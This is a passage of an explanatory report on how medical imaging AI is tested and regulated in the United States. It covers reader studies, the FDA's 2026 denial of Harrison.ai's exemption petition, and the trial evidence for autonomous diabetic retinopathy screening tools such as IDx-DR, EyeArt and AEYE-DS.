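A standalone test measures what the software finds on its own, while a reader study measures how clinicians perform when they use it. The two can rank products differently. Suppose a radiologist working alone finds 80 of 100 lung nodules. Program A marks those 80 and 10 more. Program B marks 70, including 15 that the radiologist overlooks. If the radiologist accepts every correct mark, A raises the total to 90 and B raises it to 95, even though B is less sensitive.

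But radiologists do not accept every correct mark. In the experiment by Nishikawa and colleagues, they ignored 71% of the correct marks on cancers that screening had missed. At that rate, A would add about three nodules and B about four. Testing the software alone would not show how small the gain is or that B helps more.

The standalone test is still useful. A program can process thousands of images overnight, while a reader study of that size would take months, so standalone results give better estimates for small groups of patients. They also show how often the software is wrong before anyone corrects it.

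The CADe and CADe/x sections list standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons and reader studies "as applicable", which leaves some choice of method, but the results must demonstrate that people read better with the software. CADt software is meant to get urgent scans read earlier, so the manufacturer has to show that the alerts bring those scans forward, even if the clinician's reading of them doesn't improve. The alerts' accuracy also matters, because a false alert may put an ordinary scan ahead of an urgent one.

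Autonomous software has no reader whose performance it could improve, so the eCFR section on retinal software requires accuracy figures for each result the software can report. It also requires testing "under anticipated conditions of use", because the user takes the photograph, which affects the result.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. A program detects disease in 90% of affected patients when professional photographers take the pictures. A primary care clinic then screens 100 patients with the disease, and a medical assistant takes blurred photographs of 20 of them. The program rejects 12 of these as unreadable and wrongly calls the other 8 negative. From the 80 good photographs, it detects 72 cases and misses 8. Its sensitivity among the 88 patients who received a result is therefore 82%. Of the 28 patients without a positive result, the 12 with unreadable photographs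 may still be safe if the clinic sends them to an eye specialist, but the 16 with false negatives will go home undiagnosed.

For this reason the manufacturer must also measure how results vary with the user and the camera, and test whether its training programme works. IDx-DR's trial, for example, took place in primary care. The section does not require the manufacturer to show that the software matches an ophthalmologist, or that patients with positive results get treatment.

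### How a reader study works

The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case (MRMC) study, in which a group of clinicians interprets the same images with and without the software. The manufacturer writes the protocol in advance, including the main measure of success, so that it cannot try several measures and report the one that makes the product look best.

Researchers first collect cases. A random sample of 300 mammograms might contain one or two cancers, so they enrich the set, perhaps to 100 mammograms with cancer and 200 without. They can also add uncommon types of lesion. The CADe/x section allows enrichment only to obtain enough cases from important groups. Otherwise, the set must represent typical patients, so a manufacturer can't improve the results by choosing mostly large, obvious tumours.

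Each case then needs a reference standard, which is the best available evidence of whether the patient had the disease. For a cancer this is usually a biopsy, and for a normal mammogram it may be a later examination that was also normal. For a suspected wrist fracture, a panel of experts may have to decide from the X-ray and any later scans. If the panel misses a faint fracture that the software finds, the study counts the software's correct finding as a false positive. If the software shows the location of an abnormality, the reference standard must also record where the abnormality is.

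In one common study design, each clinician reads every case twice, several weeks apart to forget the images. Half the readings in the first round use the software, and the conditions swap in the second, because otherwise practice during the first round could look like a benefit of the software. In the design Nishikawa preferred, the clinician reads each case unaided and then immediately again with the software. This suits software used as a second reader and takes less time, but clinicians may hurry the first reading.

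Readers often score each case for suspicion, say from 0 to 100. The researchers use these scores to calculate each reader's AUROC, which is the probability that the reader gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen case without cancer. They then average the difference between the two conditions across readers. In the MammoScreen study, this probability rose by about three percentage points. The number of cancers found also depends on the score at which readers would recall a woman, so the rise does not mean that they found 3% more cancers.

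The researchers then have to show that the gain is not due to chance. They want to know about radiologists and patients in general, but they have tested only a sample of each. With J readers and N cases, the variance of the average gain is roughly

V = V_R / J + V_C / N + V_RC / (J × N)

where V_R reflects differences between readers in how much the software helps them, V_C reflects differences between cases, and V_RC covers the remaining variation when a particular reader meets a particular case. Suppose there are 16 readers and 240 cases, with V_R = 0.0009, V_C = 0.024 and V_RC = 0.2. The variance is then about 0.00021, and its square root, the standard error, is 0.014. A measured gain of 0.03 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.002 to 0.058, which only just excludes zero. With 32 readers the standard error falls to 0.012, but no number of extra readers can bring it below 0.010,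 because they would all be reading the same 240 cases. This is why a study needs many readers and many cases.

Even a precise result shows only how readers perform in an experiment. When a third of the cases have cancer, readers may become more suspicious than they are in a clinic, where nearly every mammogram is normal. They also have no patients waiting, and their decisions affect nobody. The study is too short to show whether they come to depend on the software or grow tired of its false marks. Mammography CAD improved sensitivity in reader studies, but the large studies of American clinics found no clear benefit.

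Readers' average accuracy can also rise even if the software makes them less accurate on some cases. Suppose the software is right on 200 of 240 cases and wrong on the other 40. If readers' accuracy rises by 10 percentage points on the first group and falls by 20 on the second, their overall accuracy rises by 5 points. The CAD sections require results for different kinds of lesion, equipment and patient, but not separate results for the cases the software got wrong. A manufacturer could therefore meet the requirement without showing that readers catch the software's errors.

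### Why reviewable image software is still a device

Some software that helps clinicians make decisions needs no FDA review. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed certain decision-support functions from the legal definition of a device. To be excluded, software must meet all four of the law's conditions, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

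1. The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from certain other equipment.
2. Its purpose must be to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It must support health professionals or give them recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
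4. It must let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

QuantX, an assistive imaging tool, fails the first condition because it analyses MRI scans. A radiologist using it can look at the lesion, compare it with known cases and reject the score, which may seem to satisfy the fourth condition, but a product must meet all four. Under this law, a clinician's ability to check the software matters only for products that do not analyse images or signals.

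Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, replacing the 2022 version. According to ACR, functions that analyse medical images to generate diagnostic recommendations remain under FDA oversight under the revised guidance. Online services that interpret images directly for consumers generally do too.

Software that works with text has more room to stay outside regulation than software that analyzes images. ACR notes that a program that uses medical records and clinical guidelines to give a professional a single appropriate recommendation may stay outside regulation if it meets all four conditions. For example, a program might take the size of a lung nodule from a radiologist's written report and suggest when to repeat the scan. A program that measures the nodule on the scan itself is a device, even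 if it suggests the same date. However, a researcher quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* warned that a language model could generate a wrong recommendation that the professional does not catch.

### The Harrison.ai petition

Companies that make imaging software are thus still subject to the device rules, but the law lets the FDA exempt class II devices from the 510(k) requirement. In October 2025, the Australian company Harrison.ai requested such an exemption for much of the CAD market. The consulting firm Rubrum Advising filed the petition, which Carey dates to 21 October in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*.

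Under the terms FDA (2025) proposed on 29 December, the exemption would cover specified products in all four CAD categories. A company with one clearance for a CADe, CADx or CADe/x product could sell further products in any of those three categories without a new 510(k). A CADt clearance would exempt only further CADt products. So a company with clearance for a program that marks lung nodules on X-rays could start selling one that scores breast lesions on MRI scans without prior FDA review.

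The special controls would still require the company to test the software, but the company would judge the results itself before selling the product. In exchange, it would monitor the software in use and supply it only to sites that trained their staff. Users responsible for interpreting the images would have to be able to do so without the software.

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a petition of this kind counts as granted if the FDA does not respond within 180 days of receiving it. If the FDA received this petition on the day it was dated, the deadline was 19 April 2026.

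Harrison.ai mainly argued that American clinicians have fewer AI tools than clinicians elsewhere because companies cut features from products they sell in the United States. Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices from premarket* reports that the company preferred studies that test many findings together. A radiologist checks a chest X-ray for pneumonia, fractures and tumours at the same time. Testing each finding separately quickly becomes expensive. If a program covered 100 findings and each needed 50 positive cases, a study could require 5,000 positive cases. If 16 readers each read every case twice, that would make 160,000 readings. The total would be lower because some patients would have several findings, but it would still be large.

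The company also described a shortage of radiologists and low use of AI in the United States. These are reasons to want more useful software, but they don't show that FDA review is the main obstacle. Hospitals may also hesitate because of cost, weak evidence or the work of connecting a product to their systems.

Two other vendors, Lunit and Quibim, supported the petition, though Quibim wanted transparency measures and training for qualified users. Lunit argued that repeating the 510(k) process "for every minor software update or new lesion type" added little safety for experienced manufacturers. But these cases differ, because a new lesion type requires new training data and a new test, while a minor update may leave the software's behaviour almost unchanged.

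The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the exemption. It argued that one product's success does not predict another's, because performance depends on the disease, the type of image and the patients. It also warned that imaging software can miss a finding without showing any sign of malfunction. The Coalition for Health AI and the Patient Alliance for Safe Imaging also opposed the exemption. The industry was not united, since RevealDx, a vendor that had recently obtained its own clearance, opposed it too.

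ACR proposed conditions in case the FDA agreed to the idea, rather than rejecting it outright. It wanted earlier clearances to count only if they involved the same device type and a relevant kind of image. Otherwise, a company could get an easy product cleared just to qualify for the exemption on a harder one. ACR also pointed out that the public would lose the 510(k) summaries, its main source of information about how these products perform. Large hospitals might be able to test the software themselves, but small practices would have to trust the manufacturer.

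### Why the FDA refused

The FDA denied the petition in full on 1 April 2026 in a 16-page letter. Aguilar (2026) noted in *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices* that the agency did so despite the Trump administration's instructions to remove barriers for companies making health AI. The agency argued that the exemption would not serve the public interest and that the law did not permit it, according to Al-Faruque (2026) in *This Week at FDA*.

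A central issue was whether clearance for one product shows that a manufacturer can be trusted with the next. AuntMinnie reported the FDA's answer that a company may hold a clearance without being proficient in the methods used to develop the device. For instance, it might have bought the product from another firm. Even a skilled developer needs different data, clinical knowledge and reference standards for a new disease.

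As evidence, the agency cited its own experience. Over several years, it had put every 510(k) under one CAD product code on hold, stopping the review to ask for more information. According to AuntMinnie, the reasons in each case included problems with the methods or results of performance testing, and many of the manufacturers already had an authorised CAD product. But Harrison.ai's reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, attributes the holds to performance testing "in most cases".

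The FDA concluded from the holds that experienced companies still submit inadequate evidence, while Harrison.ai thought that if every application fails at first, the requirements need to be reconsidered. The figure alone doesn't show who is right, because a hold may reveal a dangerous weakness or only a missing analysis. It would help to know how often companies changed the software or restricted its use before the FDA cleared it, but Harrison.ai says the agency does not systematically track how often companies remove findings or narrow a product's use in response to the FDA's questions.

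The FDA also refused to treat CADe and CADx as interchangeable. Harrison.ai had argued that their special controls were largely the same, and the wording partly supports this, since both sections require better reader performance. The agency objected because the two kinds of software perform different tasks. A CADe program searches the image, so researchers evaluating it need to know how many abnormalities it misses and how many false marks it makes. A CADx program scores a finding that the user has selected, so they need to know how well its scores separate cancers from benign lesions. A program could score lesions very well and still miss half of them if it had to find them itself. Experience with one kind of test is therefore weak evidence that a company can design the other.

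Another dispute was over whether radiologists would notice if the software became less safe. When the FDA considers an exemption, it asks whether a change that made the device less safe would either be readily noticed by users before it caused harm or not materially increase the risk. The petition claimed that radiologists readily detect such changes in CAD software by looking at the images. The FDA replied that the patient's true condition is often unknown when the software gives its result. If software marks a suspicious area on a mammogram, for example, the physician may need a biopsy to find out whether the mark is correct.

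A gradual loss of accuracy is even harder to notice. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year, 25 of which show cancer, and an update reduces the software's sensitivity from 90% to 80%. The software will miss two or three more cancers over the year, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The radiologist will learn of a particular miss only if they spot the cancer unaided or it turns up later. Unlike an obvious error, such as a mark on the wrong side of the chest, a loss of sensitivity becomes apparent only when someone collects results from many patients.

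The petition had also cited the small number of reported adverse events. According to Aguilar, the FDA answered that these reports do not capture performance failures such as false positives, and that its own reviews may have prevented some problems. ACR had explained that a radiologist who disagrees with the software normally writes the correct interpretation in the patient's report and moves on to the next case. Few would also report the disagreement to the FDA's database, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that the software is accurate.

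Harrison.ai's proposed monitoring did not persuade the FDA either. Each manufacturer would have assessed its product's risks and chosen a monitoring plan to match, and the petition gave the agency no way to evaluate those plans. In its letter, the FDA called this arrangement "neither consistent with the statute nor in the best interest of public health". Moreover, monitoring finds problems only after the software has reached patients, whereas a 510(k) review can stop a weak product before then.

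In its reply, Harrison.ai endorsed a suggestion from the public comments that standalone studies should replace MRMC reader studies as the main evidence, since clinicians routinely verify what the software recommends. ACR had raised a similar possibility for products restricted to users who can interpret the images independently. The argument relies on the clinician's checking, which a standalone study leaves out. Reader studies are an imperfect guide to practice, but they are the only part of the usual evidence that involves a reader.

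### Planning changes in advance

The FDA suggested that companies could achieve some of the petition's aims through predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the software changes it expects to make and how it will test them. The FDA reviews the plan with the original product. The manufacturer can later make the planned changes without a new submission if they pass the agreed tests.

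For example, a company might expect to retrain its nodule software on images from a new X-ray machine. The plan could specify a separate set of 1,000 test images and require that sensitivity fall by no more than two percentage points, with no increase in false marks. The company can release the retrained version if it meets both limits, and otherwise has to keep the old version or find another solution. The plan would not allow the company to add breast cancer software, because that is a different product with a different purpose.

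Under these plans, the FDA agrees to the tests before the change takes place, while under Harrison.ai's petition the company would have decided for itself whether a new product was ready. The plans address Lunit's complaint about minor updates, but not its complaint about new lesion types. Harrison.ai likewise said in its reply that the plans do not make it easier to bring a program with many findings to market in the first place.

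RSNA wanted the FDA to make change control plans mandatory. It argued that software which never changes can become less accurate as scanners and patients change, but that poorly documented updates are also risky. It asked for detailed version histories and continued access to older versions, so that a radiology practice could investigate a sudden change in results. It also proposed letting radiologists report problems directly to the FDA, since a practice may run products from several companies and no single vendor sees how they interact.

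In June 2026 the FDA order *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* created a device type that includes such a plan in its definition. The device type covers machine-learning software that takes measurements from images. The manufacturer must document the planned changes, the methods for testing them and the risks. The label must state that a plan exists, describe the changes already made, give a version history and explain how users will learn about updates. These requirements meet some of RSNA's requests, but only for measurement software. The sections on the four CAD categories contain no equivalent labelling rules.

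Newer kinds of AI can still get clearance through the ordinary 510(k) route. Imaging Technology News reports that DeepHealth's chest X-ray product uses a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The FDA cleared the product through this route five months after the denial, but we can't tell from one clearance how much the evidence cost or whether the company left out findings to obtain it.

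## What did the first autonomous diagnostic tools have to show?

The established autonomous tools in the United States all screen for diabetic retinopathy. In this disease, high blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. The vessel walls bulge, blood leaks out and fatty deposits collect. At the most advanced stage, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed. Patients can also develop diabetic macular oedema, in which fluid swells the macula, the part of the retina that people use for reading. Treatment works best early, when many patients still see normally.

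Diabetic retinopathy suits autonomous software because the task is narrow. The software has to find one disease on a standard colour photograph, and eye specialists already had a clear threshold for referral. They grade retinopathy on the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study (ETDRS) scale. American guidelines advise a yearly check for people at levels 10 to 20, and closer follow-up or treatment for people at level 35 or above or with macular oedema. The software only has to decide whether a patient belongs in the second group, which is labelled "more than mild" diabetic retinopathy in these products.

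Many patients also go without any eye examination. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) report in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* that fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule. Mammography has no such gap, since a radiologist already reads every mammogram. An imperfect eye examination may still be a large improvement for a patient who would otherwise have none. This argument is weaker for patients who would have seen a specialist anyway.

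### How IDx-DR works

The company IDx, of Coralville, Iowa, developed IDx-DR. The company is now Digital Diagnostics, and the product is LumineticsCore. An examination has four steps:

1. A member of the clinic's staff photographs each eye twice with a Topcon NW400 camera. One photograph centres on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the fovea, the middle of the macula.
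2. A program on the clinic's computer sends the four photographs to a server. An algorithm there checks that they show the right area and that focus, colour and exposure are good enough. If not, the operator takes them again.
3. After three failed attempts, the operator gives the patient eye drops to widen the pupils and can try three more times.
4. Once the photographs pass, separate detectors search for microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines their findings into one result for the patient, usually within a minute.

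The result takes one of three forms, and the label in Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* states how the clinic should respond to each.

| Result | Next step |
|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient to an eye-care provider immediately |
| More than mild retinopathy not detected | Strongly encourage the patient to test again later, normally in 12 months |
| Insufficient image quality | Test again immediately or refer the patient |

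The third instruction matters because an unreadable photograph can be a sign of disease. A cataract may be clouding the view and hiding sight-threatening retinopathy.

Clinics decide for themselves who does each job. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (Goldstein, Weitzman and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by employees of Digital Diagnostics, describes four US health centres that had adopted the company's product. Some left it to the doctor to tell patients their results, while others let the camera operator do so. Three of the centres had no eye specialists and had to arrange where to send patients before they started using the product.

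### The pivotal trial

The main evidence for IDx-DR came from a trial at 10 primary care sites, which enrolled 900 adults between January and July 2017. All had diabetes, but none had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy or any visual symptoms. Existing staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training, so the trial tested the whole procedure with its intended users.

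After the operator got a result, a professional photographer took a second set of images with a different camera. These were in stereo, covered more than twice as much of the retina, and included optical coherence tomography (OCT), a scan that shows the retina's thickness. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center graded the photographs by majority vote without knowing the software's result, and their grades were the reference standard.

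IDx funded the trial, and at least one author belonged to the company. To limit IDx's influence, an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the results from the company until the data were final.

Among the 819 patients with both a software result and a reading-centre grade, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software detected 173 of them and missed 25. It gave 556 of the other 621 patients a negative result and 65 a false positive. The paper reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, both above the preset thresholds of 85% and 82.5%.

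The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. For specificity, the whole interval (88.3% to 92.7%) lies above the 82.5% threshold. The formal statistical test required the results only to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which they did comfortably.

The severity of the missed cases is more reassuring. The software detected every patient at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 with new vessel growth. Judged by the photographs, 24 of the 25 missed patients were at level 35, just above the threshold for referral, and the other had macular oedema. Oedema was harder to judge because a flat photograph does not show the thickness of the retina. The OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 patients. The software gave 16 of them a positive result, while the reading centre identified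 only 6 from its own photographs.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the novice operators and partly to the stricter reference standard. In the laboratory study, the experts had graded the same photographs as the software, so disease outside the frame could not be counted as a missed case.

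The paper also compares the software with ophthalmologists, who found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases in three earlier studies that used the same grading scale. No ophthalmologist examined patients for comparison in the IDx-DR trial, so this is weak evidence that the software is better than a specialist. It does suggest that the usual examination misses much early disease.

### Patients without a usable result

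Of the 892 patients who completed the trial's procedures, 73 don't appear in the main accuracy figures. The reading centre could not grade 40 of them. Even if the software had been wrong about every one of these, its sensitivity would have been 80.7% and its specificity 89.8%. The other 33 had a grade but no result from the software, because their photographs were too poor. (The FDA's summary divides the 73 slightly differently in places, into 35 and 38.)

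Ten of those 33 patients had more than mild retinopathy. Including them, the software could have found the disease in 208 patients. It gave 83% of them a positive result, 12% a negative result and 5% no result. Patients who get no result depend on the clinic to follow the label and refer them.

The software produced a result for 96.1% of patients with a reading-centre grade, but one set of photographs was enough for only about 65% of patients, and nearly a quarter needed eye drops. Almost half of the 73 patients without a complete comparison had clouded lenses, compared with a tenth of the others.

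### Why there are two sets of accuracy figures

The FDA's summary of the trial, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, gives an observed sensitivity of 87.4% (173 out of 198) and specificity of 89.5% (556 out of 621). It also reports the paper's headline figures, 87.2% and 90.7%, which are corrected for enrichment.

Partway through the trial, the researchers began recruiting people with especially high blood sugar because they needed more cases of retinopathy. This group supplied 218 of the 621 patients who had no retinopathy or only mild retinopathy. Because the group was not typical of people with diabetes, the statisticians estimated specificity without it, at 90.7%. The counts imply that specificity among the extra recruits was only about 87%, perhaps because more of them had mild retinopathy close to the threshold.

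The small change in sensitivity comes from a statistical method called the Firth adjustment. The paper did not correct sensitivity for enrichment. With a single proportion, the adjustment amounts to adding half a patient to the detected group and half to the missed group, which gives 173.5 divided by 199, or 87.2%. The observed figures describe the people in the trial, but the corrected specificity is a better guide to an ordinary clinic.

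### What the errors mean for patients

The value of a result also depends on how common the disease is. About 24% of the trial's patients had more than mild retinopathy, partly because of the enrichment. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients at that prevalence and at 10%, using a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

| | 24% prevalence | 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
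| Patients with the disease | 240 | 100 |
| Detected | 209 | 87 |
| Missed | 31 | 13 |
| Patients without the disease | 760 | 900 |
| Correctly negative | 689 | 816 |
| False alarms | 71 | 84 |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 51% |
| Negative predictive value | 96% | 98.5% |

If 10% of the patients tested have the disease, only about half of those with a positive result have it. A false alarm means an appointment with a specialist, possibly a day off work, and some worry. The FDA saw little medical risk in this, because people with diabetes should have their eyes examined every year anyway and the specialist will correct the mistake. False alarms are a bigger problem where specialists are scarce, because each one takes an appointment that another patient could have used.

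No specialist sees the photographs, so nobody corrects a false negative at the time. About one in 23 patients with a negative result has the disease when prevalence is 24%, and about one in 65 when it is 10%.

The FDA gave two reasons for accepting this risk. Retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screenings offer further chances to find it, and patients should still see an eye-care professional as usual. The second reason is weak because the software is meant largely for people who don't see one.

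The first reason holds only if patients return, and only because their disease will be more obvious by then. In a separate study, three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, on two cameras of the same model. The software gave 23 of the patients the same result every time. This consistency is desirable, but it suggests that repeating the test the next day would seldom correct a miss. A year later, the disease may have reached the more severe levels, and the software missed no patients at those levels in the main trial.

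### One disease and one camera

The label restricts LumineticsCore to people aged 22 or older who have diabetes but no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. It excludes anyone who is pregnant, has had retinal surgery or laser treatment, or reports blurred vision, floaters or uncorrectable vision loss. These patients need a full examination even if their photographs look normal. The result is only a screening diagnosis. According to the label, the software does not check for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to develop.

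The trial gives some idea of how often a tool designed to detect one disease can miss others. The reading centre noticed an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 patients, six of whom received a negative result for retinopathy. Another 26 patients had deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration, and 13 of them also received a negative result. The rest were referred, but only because the software had reported retinopathy.

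Abràmoff and colleagues estimated that about two of the six patients with enlarged cups had glaucoma, or roughly 0.2% of everyone tested. That may be too low, since photographs alone cannot rule out glaucoma. The test leaves these patients worse off only if a negative result leads them to skip an eye examination they would otherwise have attended. The trial did not measure how often that happens. FDA's *TPLC*, a database page on this type of device, lists a single adverse-event report, from 2025, with the codes for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. The listing does not show whether the software's result delayed the diagnosis.

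The label also names one camera, the Topcon NW400, and a later trial showed why the choice of camera matters. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of the software adapted to a cheaper handheld camera, the RetinaVue 700, which takes one photograph of each eye, with lower contrast and a smaller field of view. Sensitivity was 81.5% and specificity 82.2%. The software missed 14 of the 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease, 12 of them because of macular oedema.

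Most of the loss came from the handheld photographs, in which the reading centre's experts found even less disease than the software did. The reference standard also strongly affected the result. The software's sensitivity per eye was 97.3% when measured against the experts' reading of the handheld images, but 79.6% against the full set of professional images.

The 2024 paper, whose authors include employees of Digital Diagnostics and the camera's manufacturer, argues that wider access would make up for the lower sensitivity. If the cheaper camera let clinics examine at least 7% more patients, the adapted software would find more disease overall than the original. The arithmetic is sound, but the benefit goes to patients who would otherwise have had no examination. If a clinic replaced its desktop camera with the handheld one, its existing patients would get a worse test.

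### EyeArt and AEYE-DS

The FDA cleared a second product, Eyenuk's EyeArt, in 2020. It also uses two photographs of each eye but reports on each eye separately, and it distinguishes more-than-mild retinopathy from disease that threatens sight. This distinction could help a clinic decide who needs an urgent appointment. EyeArt analyses the photographs with several neural networks and combines their outputs, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*.

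*Pivotal Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Autonomous Detection* (2021) reports a trial of EyeArt in which 893 people completed the protocol. EyeArt's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95.1% and its specificity was 89.0%. Some of the 15 sites were eye clinics, so the trial is less direct evidence about primary care than the IDx-DR trial.

The third product, AEYE-DS from AEYE Health, needs only one photograph of each eye. The FDA cleared it for a desktop camera in 2022 and for a handheld one, the Optomed Aurora, in 2024. Its trial results appeared in August 2026 in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026), which describes three studies. Several of its authors work for the company. The table shows each product's results for more than mild retinopathy.

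| Product and camera | People in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR, desktop | 892 | 87.2% | 90.7% | 96.1% of patients |
| EyeArt, without eye drops | 893 | 95.5% of eyes | 85.0% of eyes | 87.4% of eyes (97.4% with drops if needed) |
| AEYE-DS, desktop | 517 | 93% | 91% | 99% of patients |
| AEYE-DS, handheld | 362 | 93% | 89% | 99% of patients |

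These figures cannot be used to rank the products, because EyeArt's are per eye and the others are per patient. A patient counts as positive if either eye does, so the software has two chances to detect the disease and two to raise a false alarm. In the RetinaVue trial, for example, specificity was 88.4% per eye but 82.2% per patient.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues present AEYE-DS as more accurate than IDx-DR, but the published percentages for its desktop study correspond to detecting the disease in only 53 of 57 patients who had it. With so few patients, the confidence interval for sensitivity is wide, from 83 to 97%, and covers most of the interval for IDx-DR. The paper describes studies of more than 1,200 patients, but the 317 people in the second study had already taken part in the first, so the number of individuals was closer to 900. The software's clearer advantage is practical, since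 it needs fewer photographs and only about one patient in ten needed eye drops.

The AEYE-DS results also match the prevalence example. In the desktop study, 12.3% of patients had more than mild retinopathy, and the positive predictive value was 60%. The positive predictive value in the main handheld study was 53%, so almost half the referrals were false alarms, even with a sensitivity of 93%.

### Did more patients get an examination?

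A tool meant to reach people who miss eye examinations has to get more of them examined, as well as read photographs correctly. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) report the ACCESS trial, which tested this in 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. Half had an IDx-DR examination during their visit. The others received a referral to an eye-care provider and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. Within six months, 100% of the first group and 22% of the second had completed an examination.

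A result of 100% was almost certain because patients were tested on the day they joined the trial. Same-day testing is also the practical argument for the software, since it removes the second appointment, at which most patients drop out. The patients were younger than the label allows, and a retina specialist reviewed all the photographs as a precaution, which would not happen in routine autonomous use. One author is affiliated with the manufacturer.

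In the trial, 16 of the 25 patients with a positive result (64%) went on to see an eye-care provider, compared with 22% of the control group. This comparison needs care because the patients with a positive result had just been told they probably had an eye disease, while the control group had been told only that they were due for a check. Measured against the specialist's review, the software had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%, which corresponds to 10 true positives and 15 false positives. Most of the young people with a positive result may therefore not have needed the referral.

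A trial in Bangladesh tested whether the software could save specialists' time. Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, randomly assigned 105 clinic days to one of two procedures. Eligible patients with diabetes had the software examination every day. On control days they all then saw a specialist, while on the other days those with a negative result went home without seeing one. Among patients with diabetes, the clinic completed 1.59 visits per specialist hour on the days it relied on the software and 1.14 on control days, a 40% gain.

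The specialists completed about 1.12 visits per hour under both procedures, so the gain consists of the 331 patients whom the software sent home. The software shortened the wait for those patients and left the specialists with more complex cases, but the clinic did not schedule more treatments per day. The trial involved only three specialists at one very busy clinic, and some of its authors worked for the manufacturer. The gain could be much smaller in a clinic with fixed appointments and empty slots.

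### Accuracy and referrals in routine use

Several large studies suggest that accuracy remains reasonably high outside the original trials. An earlier version of EyeArt had a sensitivity of 91.3% and a specificity of 91.1% over more than 100,000 patient visits, according to *The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System*, which company employees helped write. In the Bangladesh trial, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 84.0% when judged against a human grader. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* describes a programme in Thailand where another system examined 7,651 patients and detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases.

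Image quality has been a bigger problem. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025), which compared IDx-DR with ophthalmologists in Germany, lists missing and low-quality images among the main difficulties of screening in practice. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) reports that in one American programme that did not use eye drops, IDx-DR could not grade 35% of images, and in another, EyeArt could not grade 29%.

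Failures on this scale make the software less useful to a clinic. Suppose the software examines 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, and the clinic refers everyone who tests positive or gets no result. If 4% of patients have unreadable photographs, the clinic refers about 200 people. If 35% do, it refers about 460, most of them only because their photographs were unreadable. Sensitivity and specificity could be the same in both cases, since they are calculated only from patients who got a result.

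Finding disease also helps patients only if they then get care. An academic review by Leigh and colleagues combined six studies that compared referrals after AI screening with the usual arrangements. Patients in the AI programmes were 1.89 times as likely to attend their follow-up appointment (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 3.03). The researchers rated the certainty of this evidence as low because the results varied widely. Some programmes also telephoned patients to arrange the appointment or sent reminders, which could explain part of the improvement.

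A randomised trial in Rwanda, one of the six, isolated the effect of giving results faster. Software selected all 275 patients for referral. Half of them learned the result immediately, and the others waited three to five days for a human grader. In the first group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% in the second. The benefit here came from telling patients before they left, which a human grader could also do if one were available at the clinic.

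These tools still examine only a small share of the patients who might benefit. A US billing code for autonomous eye examinations has existed since 2021, and Hanhart and colleagues cite the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics using IDx-DR. But *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, a 2025 review, reports that under 5% of American patients with diabetes had AI screening between 2019 and 2023, and Dvey-Aharon and colleagues put AI's share of all screenings at less than 0.1%.

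Staffing seems to be part of the reason. At one of the health centres that Goldstein and colleagues described, monthly examinations rose from 8 to 95 within three months after a clinician took charge of the programme. *Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Among Federally Qualified Health Center Patients Using Point-of-Care AI* is the protocol for a randomised trial that will compare autonomous screening with ordinary referral in American community health centres. Trained research assistants will operate the cameras, so the trial's results may be better than a busy clinic could achieve with its own staff.

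## Where may software report an image that no radiologist reads?

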